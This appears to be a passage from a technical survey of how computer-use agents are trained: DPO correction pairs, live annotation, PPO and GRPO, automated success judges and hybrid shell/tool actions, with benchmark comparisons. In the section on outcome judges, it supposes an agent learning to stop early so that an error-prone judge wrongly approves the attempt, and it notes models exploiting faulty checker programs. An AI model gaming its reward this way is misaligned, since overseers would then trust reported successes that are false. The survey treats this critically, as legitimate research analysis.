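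OSWorld scores also depend on how unfinished attempts are counted. A few of the benchmark's tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by recognizing this. Qin and colleagues counted any attempt that ended without a call to Finished() as declaring the task impossible, so UI-TARS could pass such a task by running out of steps. For *ARPO*, an RL project, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reran UI-TARS-7B-DPO and measured 15.6 percent. When they stopped converting a final action into a declaration of failure, the score fell to 11.3 percent, a loss of about 16 tasks.

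The SFT and DPO models were both scored leniently, so the lenient scoring doesn't explain the gain by itself. But DPO may have changed how often the model calls Finished(), and that alone could raise or lower the score under these rules.

### Building the pairs without annotators

Xue and colleagues use the same two kinds of pair for EvoCUA but produce them automatically. They take a failed attempt and a successful one at the same task or an equivalent task. A program then looks for the first step where the actions differ even though the computer is in an equivalent state, and treats the failed attempt's action there as the mistake.

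For the first pair, the preferred step comes from the successful attempt, or from a general model if the two attempts don't line up well enough. For the second pair, a model writes a thought for the preferred step that describes the unexpected screen and plans a remedy. In the rejected step, the agent continued without addressing the unexpected screen.

Treating the first difference between two attempts as the mistake is much cheaper than human annotation, but that difference isn't always the cause of the failure. An agent might fill in the postcode before the name, which is harmless, and then fail ten steps later for another reason. The method could then train the model to avoid a good action. A person reviewing the attempt would be more likely to find the real mistake.

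The results still support DPO. Xue and colleagues measured how much each stage of training added on OSWorld-Verified, starting from two different base models:

| Stage | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful attempts | +3.13 | +3.69 |
| DPO on correction pairs | +3.21 | +3.02 |
| Another round of both | +1.90 | +1.82 |

DPO added about three points with each base model, beyond the gains from training on the model's own successes. Seeing the gain with both makes this stronger evidence than the UI-TARS comparison, although here too the DPO stage involved additional training.

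Training on a large number of successful attempts may work almost as well as DPO. In an experiment with an early version of the 72B agent, Xue and colleagues left out DPO and repeated the SFT stage. The gain over the base model was 2.6 points with 20,000 samples, 6.8 with 226,000 and 8.1 with a million. The three stages in the table add up to 8.5 points for the same base model, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different versions of the agent. DPO's main advantage may be that it makes use of failures the team has already collected.

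The StepFun project teaches the model to recover from mistakes without using rejected steps. The model attempts a task on its own for 1 to 20 steps, then continues from that screen with written advice that Gemini 3 Pro has prepared from earlier attempts at the task. The advice contains a general plan, the important controls, known traps and the signs that the task is complete. If the attempt succeeds and a second model finds nothing wrong with it, the steps taken with the advice become SFT data. The trained agent never receives the advice.

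After one round, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 45.7 percent on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 39.9 percent without the advice. Restricting the handover to a narrower range of steps, such as 1 to 5 or 10 to 15, lowered the score to between 41.0 and 43.2 percent, so it helps to practise recovery from many different points. After further rounds, the model reached 55.1 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for the Qwen model it started from, and it also finished more of the attempts that the original model had derailed.

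Some of that improvement comes from successful attempts by stronger models, which were also in the training data, rather than from learning to recover. The method depends on the advised model sometimes completing the task. It rarely completes the hardest tasks, so they add little to the training data.

### DPO against SFT and RL

Lu and colleagues compared several methods directly in *ARPO*. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on the same tasks with each method and allowed the same number of attempts:

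| Method | What it learns from | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Successful attempts | 21.8 |
| DPO | Pairs of one successful and one failed attempt | 22.4 |
| KTO | Single attempts marked good or bad | 24.6 |
| GRPO | Groups of new attempts with rewards | 26.0 |
| ARPO | The same, plus stored successes | 27.3 |

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) resembles DPO but doesn't need pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It trains the model to make good outputs more likely, and bad ones less likely, than they are under a frozen copy of the model. The last two methods are forms of reinforcement learning in running software.

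In the main results of the same project, the model scored 23.5 percent before any of this training, so SFT and DPO may have made it slightly worse. The two sets of results may not be fully comparable, though, since ARPO scores 29.9 percent in one and 27.3 percent in the other. The training tasks also came from OSWorld, so the scores partly reflect how well the model learned those particular tasks with each method.

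The comparison is less favorable to DPO than a test of the UI-TARS version would have been. Lu and colleagues paired whole attempts, chosen at random, whereas Qin and colleagues paired single steps from the same situation. If a 15-step attempt fails because of one bad click, training on a whole-attempt pair teaches the model to avoid the 14 good steps too. Once the two attempts diverge, the pair also compares actions taken on different screens.

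Xue and colleagues rejected whole-attempt pairs for EvoCUA for this reason. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related problem on phones, where two attempts can differ so much in length and structure that their steps no longer correspond. The *ARPO* result is therefore good evidence against DPO on random pairs of attempts, but it provides little evidence about DPO on carefully corrected steps.

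Single-step pairs are difficult to collect on a desktop because two attempts rarely pass through the same state. The earlier *STEVE* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by applying KTO, which doesn't need pairs, to single steps. GPT-4o compared the screens before and after each action and marked the step as good only if the reasoning was sound and the action had the intended effect. Its judgments agreed well with human judgments for the first seven steps of an attempt but less well after that, when more depends on earlier steps.

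On WindowsAgentArena, an online benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, the model trained with KTO completed 14.2 percent of tasks (about 22), compared with 7.1 percent (about 11) for the SFT model. The KTO model started from a model that had already been through SFT and went through several rounds of new attempts, so some of its advantage may come from additional data.

A smaller experiment in the same project gave both methods the same 15,000 steps, half of them good, although SFT could use only the good half. Lu and colleagues then tested how well each model could still locate elements in ScreenSpot:

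| Model | Small elements | All elements |
|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 67.3 | 82.2 |
| After SFT | 61.2 | 80.5 |
| After KTO | 65.3 | 82.5 |

The model's score on elements less than 50 pixels across fell six points with SFT and two with KTO. Lu and colleagues suggest that examples of missed clicks teach the model to click more precisely. A near miss is useful for this because it differs from the right answer only in its coordinates, but SFT cannot use it.

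### Correcting the agent during the attempt

For UI-TARS-2, ByteDance had annotators correct the model while it was attempting a task. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* calls the earlier method inefficient because annotators discovered a weakness only after the task had failed, too late to step in.

In the newer method, an annotator receives a task on a virtual machine or in a test browser and works through it with the latest version of the model. At every step, the model proposes several actions with its reasoning, and the annotator either accepts one or writes a better thought and action. The software carries out the chosen action, and the model makes its next proposals from the resulting screen. The finished attempts become supervised fine-tuning data. ByteDance regularly replaces the model and the tasks so annotators keep working on the current model's weaknesses.

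The method yields more usable steps from each attempt. With the original filter, an error at step 9 of 15 lost the remaining steps, and reflection tuning recovered at most two of them. An annotator who corrects step 9 as it happens can then complete the task, making all 15 steps usable. The annotator also sees immediately whether a correction works, while someone correcting a stored attempt has to guess how the software would have responded.

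ByteDance describes the resulting data as strictly on-policy, meaning that it covers the situations the current model gets into by itself, but this is only partly accurate. Once an annotator has overruled the model, the following screens result from a human decision, and the model might never have reached them alone. Xue and colleagues consider on-policy data very important and advise using only fresh attempts by the current model, although they offer their explanation as a hypothesis.

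Live correction may also produce fewer examples of recovery. If the annotator stops the agent from clicking the close button, the page stays open and nobody has to reopen it, so the recording lacks the kind of recovery that the post-reflection pairs were meant to cover. Some of the model's mistakes will still get through when an annotator accepts a bad proposal by accident. ByteDance's recordings of novices also contain plenty of mistakes, but these may differ from the model's. ByteDance does not compare live correction with the earlier method, so its effect on recovery is unknown.

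UI-TARS-2 goes straight from SFT to RL, with no DPO stage. In RL, a failed attempt can lower the probability of the actions that led to it without anyone writing a correction.

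## Reinforcement learning in live software

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 on whole tasks with reinforcement learning (RL). The model has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. It practises in live software and learns from a single reward for each attempt.

### The machines and the tasks

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a platform of several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. A manager program assigns each attempt to a machine and reclaims it when the attempt ends or crashes. ByteDance needs this many machines because live software is slow. A step takes 4.0 seconds on average, so a 50-step attempt takes more than three minutes.

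Attempts vary in length, so a training program that waits for a whole batch to finish spends much of its time held up by the slowest attempt. ByteDance starts an update once enough attempts have finished and leaves the others for a later update. But the model can change during a long attempt, so the attempt's early and late steps may come from different versions of the model.

RL also needs many tasks, each with a way to check the result. ByteDance describes three kinds of task. For general web tasks, it began with public lists of websites and removed those that were broken, required a login or only displayed information. A vision-language model identified what people can do on each remaining site and wrote tasks based on those functions. The pipeline then dropped trivial functions, merged steps that depend on one another and reworded the instructions so that a judge could tell whether the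 agent had followed them. The final tasks cover 690 websites.

In browsing tasks, the agent must answer a question by reading web pages on the screen, without a search tool. A language model writes the questions by taking facts about a subject from a source such as Wikipedia, removing the most revealing ones and making the rest vaguer. In one question, the agent must name the record label that signed a band identified only by details such as the Scottish towns its first members came from. Other questions are chained, so that the answer to one becomes a clue in the next. ByteDance discards any question that a model can answer from memory or with one search.

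The last kind is small browser games, some written by language models. A script reads the score or level directly from the running game.

### Where each attempt goes next

ByteDance trains UI-TARS-2 in repeated cycles of continual pre-training, SFT and RL. After each cycle, the newest RL model generates attempts at tasks, either alone or with annotators correcting it live. Attempts that pass a check join the SFT data for the next round, and the rest go to continual pre-training. ByteDance repeats SFT and RL more often than the pre-training. As the model improves, more of its attempts pass the check, so the SFT data should grow faster with each round.

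ByteDance keeps the weak attempts as pre-training data so that no data is wasted. They are a small part of the pre-training mix, which is mostly general material, and they accurately show how software responds to a click. But pre-training also teaches the model to imitate the wrong clicks, which the later stages then have to undo. ByteDance does not compare this approach with discarding the weak attempts, so the value of reusing them is unknown.

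### The PPO objective and four changes to it

UI-TARS-2 trains with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses two networks, the agent itself (the policy) and a value model that predicts the reward the agent can expect from its current state. If the value model estimates a 30 percent chance of success before a click and 60 percent after it, the click has an advantage of about 0.3, and training makes the agent more likely to choose that click.

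Training maximizes the average of this quantity over all the tokens the agent wrote:

J(θ) = average of min( ρₜ Âₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Âₜ )

ρₜ = π_θ(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here q is the task, yₜ is a token and Âₜ is its estimated advantage. The ratio ρₜ is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the version that made the attempt. The clip function holds this ratio between two limits. Once the ratio rises above the upper limit for a token with positive advantage, or falls below the lower limit for one with negative advantage, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective. This stops one lucky or unlucky attempt from changing the model too much.

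An attempt at a desktop task can contain thousands of tokens, with a single reward at the end. ByteDance adopted several changes from earlier work on training language models over long sequences.

In early experiments, the value model's predictions often ran opposite to the rewards, so a good click could receive a negative advantage. ByteDance now trains the value model before RL begins. It holds the policy fixed, collects attempts and trains the value model on their outcomes until its predictions are accurate enough. Of the four changes, only this one has its own published training curve, which shows a higher reward throughout training.

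Two other changes concern λ, a setting that determines how far back the final result counts. PPO estimates an advantage by adding up the later changes in the value model's prediction:

Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in predicted reward from one token to the next, and the last δ compares the prediction with the actual reward. If λ is 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus the prediction at token t. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because it includes the effects of chance in everything that happens after token t. A lower λ makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the value model, and so more affected by that model's errors.

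The value model learns from a similar sum, but a low λ harms it more. With λ at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, for a token 200 places earlier, so the value model would learn almost nothing there directly from how the attempt ended. ByteDance therefore uses separate values of λ for the policy and the value model.

It also makes the policy's λ depend on the length l of the sequence:

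λ = 1 − 1 / (α l), with α = 0.05

λ is 0.90 for a sequence of length 200 and 0.99 for one of length 2,000. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about 1 / (1 − λ), which this form makes equal to αl, or 5 percent of the length. That is 10 for the shorter sequence and 100 for the longer one. A fixed λ of 0.95 would give 20 for both, so in a long attempt most decisions would get feedback only from what happened shortly afterwards.

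The fourth change sets the upper clipping limit higher than the lower one. Suppose both limits allow a change of 20 percent per update. An action with a probability of 1 percent can then rise only to 1.2 percent in one update, and needs about 20 such increases to reach 38 percent. With an upper limit of 30 percent, it needs about 14. A rare but useful action, such as a keyboard shortcut, can therefore become common sooner. ByteDance keeps the lower limit tight so that training does not eliminate alternatives too early.

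RL on reasoning problems often makes a model's outputs steadily less varied, but UI-TARS-2's outputs frequently became more varied during training on web tasks and games. The uneven clipping may have helped the model keep exploring, though ByteDance did not test its effect separately.

### Who decides that a task succeeded

A script can score a game, and for browsing questions a language model compares the agent's answer with the known one. General web tasks have neither a script nor a known answer, so UI-TARS-2 also serves as the outcome reward model, which scores whether a finished attempt completed the task. It bases the score on the full text history and the last five screenshots. ByteDance trained it for this role with labelled attempts and a separate round of RL on single judgments.

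On 300 attempts labelled by people, the judge reached an F1 score of 83.8. F1 combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct approvals / (2 × correct approvals + false approvals + missed successes)

A judge would score 84.0 if it approved 92 of 100 successful attempts and also approved 27 failed ones. ByteDance does not give the two error counts but says that its judge approved failed attempts relatively often.

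ByteDance argues that training still worked because a failed attempt may contain many correct steps. Wrongly approving the attempt rewards those steps too, and ByteDance believes this outweighs the harm of rewarding the bad ones. The argument is only partly convincing. Suppose an agent fills in a form correctly over 14 steps, then calls Finished() without submitting it. Approval rewards the 14 good steps, which would also be rewarded in successful attempts, and the false ending, which only a mistaken judge would reward. If the judge makes this mistake regularly, the agent can learn to stop early. ByteDance checked for such exploitation by hand and found no substantial signs of it, and benchmark scores rose along with the training rewards.

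Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, offer a more precise account. Let e₊ be the share of successes that a judge misses and e₋ the share of failures it approves. If the true result r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average verdict is:

average verdict = e₋ + D × r, where D = 1 − e₊ − e₋

As long as D is above zero, successful attempts get a higher average reward than failed ones, so even a poor judge pushes training in the right direction. This holds only if the judge's mistakes are random, and it can fail if the agent learns to provoke them.

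To correct the reward, they estimate the two error rates on separate tasks and solve the equation for r:

corrected reward = (verdict − e₋) / D

The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that received only the instruction and the final screenshot. On Linux, it missed 52 percent of successes and approved 25 percent of failures, so D was only about 0.23. With these error rates, an approval becomes a reward of 3.30 and a rejection becomes −1.12. Over many attempts, rewards average 1 for successes and 0 for failures, as intended, but individual rewards are very noisy.

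Sumyk and Kosovan trained UI-TARS with PPO on both kinds of reward and measured these success rates, in percent:

| Training | macOSWorld | WindowsAgentArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Raw verdicts, one model for all systems | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Corrected, one model for all systems | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Raw verdicts, one model per system | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
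| Corrected, one model per system | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

With one model per system, training on corrected rewards produced scores that averaged 12.6 points higher than the untrained baseline and 5.1 points higher than training on raw verdicts. Training on raw verdicts also improved scores on all three benchmarks, including OSWorld, although the paper's conclusion says that it slightly reduced performance there.

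The gain over raw verdicts is hard to attribute to the correction. When a model trains on one system, every verdict goes through the same formula, which shifts and stretches the rewards but never changes which attempts score higher. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, on average, this should not affect such training. The correction should matter more when one model trains on all systems, because the judge's error rates differ between them, but there the gain was only 1.6 points. The gain may instead come from larger rewards acting like a higher learning rate. The experiment provides stronger evidence that an agent can be trained with a small, error-prone judge than that the correction is necessary.

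Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on phones with a different judge. In *MobileForge*, they trained a Qwen agent on the verdicts of a judge built entirely from Qwen models, which agreed with reference labels on 77 percent of attempts. Training raised the number of AndroidWorld tasks the agent completed from 47 to 52, out of 116. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the judge's final decision, the agent completed 55.

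A judge can also improve by gathering more evidence, because many results, such as a file's permissions or a setting saved in the background, never appear in a screenshot. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that operates the software itself. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If those are not enough to reach a verdict, it looks at earlier screenshots, and then it runs commands or clicks through the software. On a balanced set of attempts from OSWorld-Verified, this raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 84.7 to 92.9 percent.

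The summary leaves out the agent's plans so that mistaken reasoning does not sway the verifier. That choice is debatable, since *OSReward* found that judges did slightly worse without the agent's thoughts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, attempting a task took 28.5 steps on average and checking it took another 17.4, so verification would add about 60 percent to the number of steps. These accuracy figures measure how well the verifier judges, not how much an agent would improve by training on the verdicts.

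Tencent's Hy Frontier Team avoids most of that cost in *UI-Mate* (2026) by generating a checking program along with each training task. Each program must reject the computer's starting state and accept a finished example. An audit found that about 18 percent of the programs that passed this test still did not match their instructions. Of the faults, 40 percent came from overly strict matching, 23 percent from checks that tested nothing meaningful and 19 percent from checks on the wrong target.

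The team therefore tests each program on two more cases, a plausible but wrong result and a correct result reached in another way. It repairs faulty programs where it can, because difficult, realistic tasks are the most likely to have them. Mistakes in these programs harmed the team's 9-billion-parameter model more than its larger one, since the smaller model more readily learned partial or unintended solutions.

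### What RL added to UI-TARS-2

ByteDance compares the final model with the SFT model from the same round:

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.0 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 10.5% |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6 | 73.3 | 8.7 | 13.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 83.7 | 88.2 | 4.5 | 5.4% |
| 15 browser games (human = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 | 15.5 | 35.0% |

The technical report mixes figures from the last two columns. It gives the OSWorld gain as nearly 10.5 percent, which is the relative gain, and the AndroidWorld gain as over 8.7 percent, which is the difference in points. This makes the OSWorld gain look larger, although AndroidWorld improved more on both measures.

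The gains are about 17 tasks on OSWorld, 10 on AndroidWorld and 13 or 14 on Online-Mind2Web. If each score comes from a single run, chance alone could plausibly produce any one of these gains, but it is much less likely to produce all three.

The OSWorld and AndroidWorld results are also the more interesting ones, because most of the web training took place in a browser. Some of what the model learned there seems to carry over to desktop programs and phones. However, the final model also includes versions trained on other tasks, so browser training may not fully explain these results.

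The agent improved most in the games, where it practised on the tested tasks themselves with exact rewards. Even so, its scores fell in three games while rising in 12. In *Infinity-Loop*, it went from 1.6 to 6.1, close to the human score of 6.6, but in *Gem-11* it dropped from 84.9 to 63.9.

All these figures measure the final round of RL. The SFT model had already trained on the best attempts of earlier RL models, so its 43.0 on OSWorld includes some of the gains from earlier RL. RL probably contributed more over the whole cycle than the table suggests, but measuring this would require a comparison model that had never trained on attempts by RL models.

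### PPO or GRPO

GRPO, the method *GTA1* used for single clicks, compares attempts within a group, so it doesn't require training a separate value model. However, every step in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped complete the task.

ByteDance chose PPO over GRPO because PPO earned consistently higher rewards, with smaller swings, in a preliminary comparison. The comparison covers rewards during training on the browsing and general web tasks, but does not include benchmark scores.

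Most of the later projects used GRPO anyway, with modifications. Tencent's *UI-Mate* addresses a problem caused by failed attempts, which tend to be longer than successful ones. Suppose a group has one success (reward 1) in 10 steps and one failure (reward 0) in 30. The average reward is 0.5, so each successful step gets +0.5 and each failed step gets −0.5. The totals are +5 and −15, so the failure dominates the update. *UI-Mate* instead weights the average by the number of steps, which gives 10 / 40 = 0.25. Each successful step then gets +0.75 and each failed step −0.25, for totals of +7.5 and −7.5.

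The same team can also use a teacher model to identify the steps that made progress or caused a failure, and give those steps more weight. This partly replaces PPO's value model. ByteDance's result therefore supports PPO over ordinary GRPO, but neither team compares PPO with GRPO that includes these fixes.

### Training specialists and averaging them

ByteDance did not train one model on all the tasks together. The tasks differ so much in their actions and length that joint training would have been unstable and too expensive. It started several RL runs from the same SFT model, each on one kind of task, and then took a weighted average of the resulting parameters:

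θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … , where the weights α are at least 0 and add up to 1

If a parameter is 0.40 in the browsing specialist and 0.52 in the games specialist, averaging with equal weights would set it to 0.46. This can work because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay close enough that their averages also perform well. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work.

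ByteDance reports that the merged model does almost as well as the best specialist in each area without further training. The company gives no scores for the specialists, so the size of the gap is unclear.

Other projects also found drawbacks to mixing platforms. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of agents from Alibaba trained on phones, desktops and the web. Performance swung up and down when the team mixed phone and desktop attempts in training, and improved more steadily when they trained on phones first and then on desktops. In Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment with corrected rewards, a separate model for each operating system beat the shared model on all three benchmarks.

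Joint training can help when the tasks are closely related. ByteDance trained one model on the same kind of information search both through the screen alone and with additional tools. It did better on the screen-only version than a model trained only on that version, even though it had half as much screen-only practice.

### Four recipes from 2026

Four projects from 2026 apply these ideas differently:

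| Project | What the model learns from | What happens to uninformative attempts | Gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA | Successful attempts, then pairs of a mistaken and a better step | Failures supply the mistaken steps | 8.2 points on OSWorld-Verified from SFT and DPO |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | Groups of whole attempts, with GRPO | It runs extra attempts to get a mix of results | Training curves only |
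| UI-Mate | Groups of whole attempts, with GRPO | It drops groups in which every result is the same | 24.5 points on OSWorld-Verified from SFT and RL |
| MobileForge | Groups of single actions, with GRPO | It drops tasks the agent always completes | 10.4 and 11.2 points on AndroidWorld |

These gains aren't directly comparable because the starting models, tests and stages differ. EvoCUA's gain is for the version built on Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, and UI-Mate's is for the 27-billion-parameter model.

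EvoCUA is the furthest from conventional RL, because the stages that Xue and colleagues measured use neither PPO nor GRPO. But its data also comes from the model's own attempts at tasks in live software.

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all end the same way, a problem Xu and colleagues focused on for GUI-Owl-1.5. If an agent completes a task 10 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 43 percent chance of containing no success. They therefore run several times as many attempts as they need and choose a group from them at random. If the whole group failed but an extra attempt succeeded, they swap that success into the group. With 32 attempts, the chance that none succeeds falls to about 3 percent.

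All the attempts still come from the current model, which Xu and colleagues consider important. However, the swap makes the model's success rate look slightly higher than it is, because a group that would have had no successes now always has one. Practising only on tasks with unstable results also led to faster learning and a higher final score than practising on all tasks.

*UI-Mate* gives the agent more practice in applications where it has recently done badly and on tasks it completes only some of the time. Keeping the agent's earlier thoughts in its input only during testing raised the SFT model's scores by 3.4 points. Keeping them during RL unexpectedly led to lower scores, because the agent became confident too early and explored less.

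In MobileForge, a program explores the target apps and turns what it finds into tasks, so people don't have to write them. The agent attempts each task several times. After each attempt, a judge assesses the result, marks the reasonable steps and writes a hint for the next try. In one case, the agent typed a recording's name after text already in the box. The hint was to clear the box first, and the next attempt succeeded.

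Liu and colleagues then keep the reasonable steps from the best attempt and apply GRPO to them one at a time. A new action scores 0.2 for having the same type as the stored one and up to 0.8 for matching its details. The model makes its attempts in live apps, but the updates only compare new actions with stored ones, so this reward has the same weakness as offline tests. The method still produced better agents than SFT on the same data. SFT without hints sometimes made the model worse.

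Liu and colleagues trained two models on 900 generated tasks that used AndroidWorld's own apps. With one attempt per task, a general Qwen model rose from 40.5 to 50.9 percent on AndroidWorld, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B rose from 56.0 to 67.2 percent. On MobileWorld, which supplied no training data, the gains were 2.6 and 3.4 points. GUI-Owl's developers report 69.0 percent on AndroidWorld for the 8B version that does not write thoughts, which is higher than the 67.2 percent measured after training, so differences in test conditions may affect the score as much as the training did.

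All four recipes depend on tasks that the agent completes only some of the time. If an agent completes a task with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. GRPO needs both successes and failures within a group, and EvoCUA needs one of each to form a pair. MobileForge partly avoids this limitation, because the judge's marks let it learn from good steps even in tasks the agent never completes.

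Three of the four, all except GUI-Owl-1.5, also try to work out which steps deserve credit or blame. The evidence that this raises final scores is mixed. In *UI-Mate*, step-level credit and the focus on weak applications often let the agent reach similar performance in fewer than half as many updates, but they did not consistently improve it beyond that. Its developers conclude that the coverage and quality of the training tasks now limit further improvement.

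## What clicking alone costs, and what code and tools add

Some jobs take many clicks however well an agent reads the screen. Suppose a folder holds 40 photos named IMG_001.jpg to IMG_040.jpg, and the user wants each name to start with "holiday" instead of "IMG". In a typical file manager, the agent clicks a file, presses F2, types the new name and presses Enter. That makes four actions per file and 160 in all. The command line, where users type instructions to the operating system as text, needs only one line:

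`for f in IMG_*.jpg; do mv -n "$f" "holiday_${f#IMG_}"; done`

A second command can list the folder to check the result. The table compares the two methods, using UI-TARS-2's average of 4.0 seconds per step and the original UI-TARS's input of up to six screenshots, at 2,769 tokens each:

| | Clicks and keys | Script and check |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 160 | 2 |
| Chance of no error, at 1% per action | 20% | 98% |
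| Time | 10 min 40 s | 8 s |
| Screenshot tokens processed | about 2.6 million | about 8,300 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the script's advantage. Some file managers can rename files in batches, and a line of code is easier to get wrong than a click. A faulty command can also spoil all 40 names at once. But an agent limited to 50 steps, a common budget in tests, would rename only 12 files by clicking.

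Measured savings are smaller but still large. ActionEngine, a system described by Bai and colleagues that turns repeated clicking into programs, cut the cost of a task from $0.71 to $0.06 and the time from 237.5 to 118.3 seconds. *CoAct-1* (2025), which assigns each part of a task to either a programming agent or a clicking agent, averaged 10.15 steps on OSWorld, compared with about 15 for agents that only click.

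### Adding commands to the action list

A hybrid agent can click and also run code or call tools. *CUA-Master* (2026), for example, combines mouse actions and shell (command-line) commands in one action list. After a command, the model receives the printed output, any error messages and a code showing whether the command ran.

A tool is a ready-made function, such as one that sets a spreadsheet cell to a given value. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. Someone has to write each tool for a particular application, whereas a shell comes with the operating system.

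The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* includes results on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require combining facts from several web pages. Access to a terminal and tools raised UI-TARS-2's score from 7.0 to 29.6 percent in English and from 32.1 to 50.5 percent in Chinese. These questions suit tools especially well because the work is mostly finding and reading text, and a screenshot shows only one screenful at a time. OpenAI's o3, which ByteDance lists as unable to operate a screen, scored 49.7 percent in English. ByteDance does not compare UI-TARS-2's scores with and without these tools on desktop tasks.

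Practice with tools can also help a model when it has only the screen. ByteDance saw this when it trained one model to search for information both with tools and with the screen alone, and it thinks knowledge gained with the tools carried over. The value model also predicted rewards more accurately when it learned from both kinds of attempt. The evidence is training curves for one type of task, so it's unclear how far the benefit extends.

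### When extra tools lower the score

Studies disagree on whether agents benefit from tools or a shell they haven't been trained to use. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) added 158 tools to OSWorld and found that they helped most models. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) used the same benchmark and found that tools lowered the scores of every untrained model it tested. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) compared two versions of one model, and only the version that writes out its reasoning improved. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu et al., 2026) offered a shell instead of tools and reported the largest drop in scores.

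| Untrained model | Screen only (%) | With tools or shell (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 27.2 | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.3 | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.7 | 43.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9 | 48.4 | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 30.5 | 34.5 | Fan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without reasoning | 25.4 | 19.5 | Fan and colleagues |
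| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8 | 18.4 | Chen and colleagues |

Part of the conflict comes from Claude 4 Sonnet's scores without tools, since its two scores with tools are almost identical, at 43.3 and 43.5 percent. Jia and colleagues ran both conditions in the same setup, while Hu and colleagues took the screen-only figures for Claude from separate official runs. The 13.5-point loss for Claude 4.5 Sonnet may therefore be due to a different setup as much as to any confusion over tools.

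Fan and colleagues varied only the tools and ran each condition five times, which makes their comparison more reliable. Even so, tool calls explain only part of the change in scores. One model improved and the other got worse, but nearly half of the gain and about half of the loss came from GIMP, Thunderbird, VLC and Chrome, where neither model called any tools. Some of this is chance, and some may come from the tool descriptions in the prompt, which can affect a model even if it never calls a tool.

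Giving a model too many tools can lower its score. Jia and colleagues normally give the model only the tools relevant to the open application. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its score with a budget of 15 steps fell from 20.5 to 15.5 percent. Their favorable results may not fully carry over to an ordinary collection of tools, because 72 of the candidate tools came from code that o3 had written to solve OSWorld tasks. Reviewers removed tools that served only one task, but the rest may still fit the benchmark unusually well.

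*OSWorld-MCP* also reports a "tool invocation rate", the share of all tasks that an agent completed while making the right choice about tools, meaning it used a tool where one saves work and no tool where none does. Claude 4 Sonnet, the highest-scoring single model, has a rate of 36.3 percent, mostly because it completed only 43.3 percent of tasks. It chose correctly in about 84 percent of the tasks it completed. Fan and colleagues mistakenly cite the 36.3 percent as the share of tasks on which strong models call tools.

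Models do neglect tools, though. In the August 2026 study by Fan and colleagues, a tool could help on 230 of 309 tasks, but the reasoning model called one on 55. Other models call tools too often. Hu and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 5.4 tool calls on the tasks it failed, where tools were useful, and 4.3 on those it completed.

### Teaching a model when to use the shell

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose between the screen and the shell. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 trajectories, some using only the screen, some only commands, and some both. They made part of the mixed set from recordings of an agent typing commands into a terminal window key by key. They replaced the typing with direct commands and kept the result only if it still worked when replayed.

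Next came RL on 3,000 tasks in live software. For each task, the team ran 16 attempts with the screen alone, 16 with the shell alone and 16 with both, and labelled the task according to whether the shell gave a clear advantage. During training, a successful attempt earned a small bonus if its use of the shell matched this label:

reward = task reward + 0.1 × (1 if the attempt succeeded and its shell use matched the label, otherwise 0)

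A separate penalty applied to any command that failed to run. It affected only that command's tokens, so one typing error didn't count against the whole attempt.

The team trained a second model on the same RL tasks with the screen alone, which makes it possible to separate the value of the shell from the value of training:

| Stage | Screen only | Screen and shell |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% in 31.6 steps | 18.4% in 22.1 steps |
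| After SFT | 44.2% in 26.3 steps | 46.0% in 19.8 steps |
| After SFT and RL | 50.4% in 22.1 steps | 53.6% in 14.0 steps |

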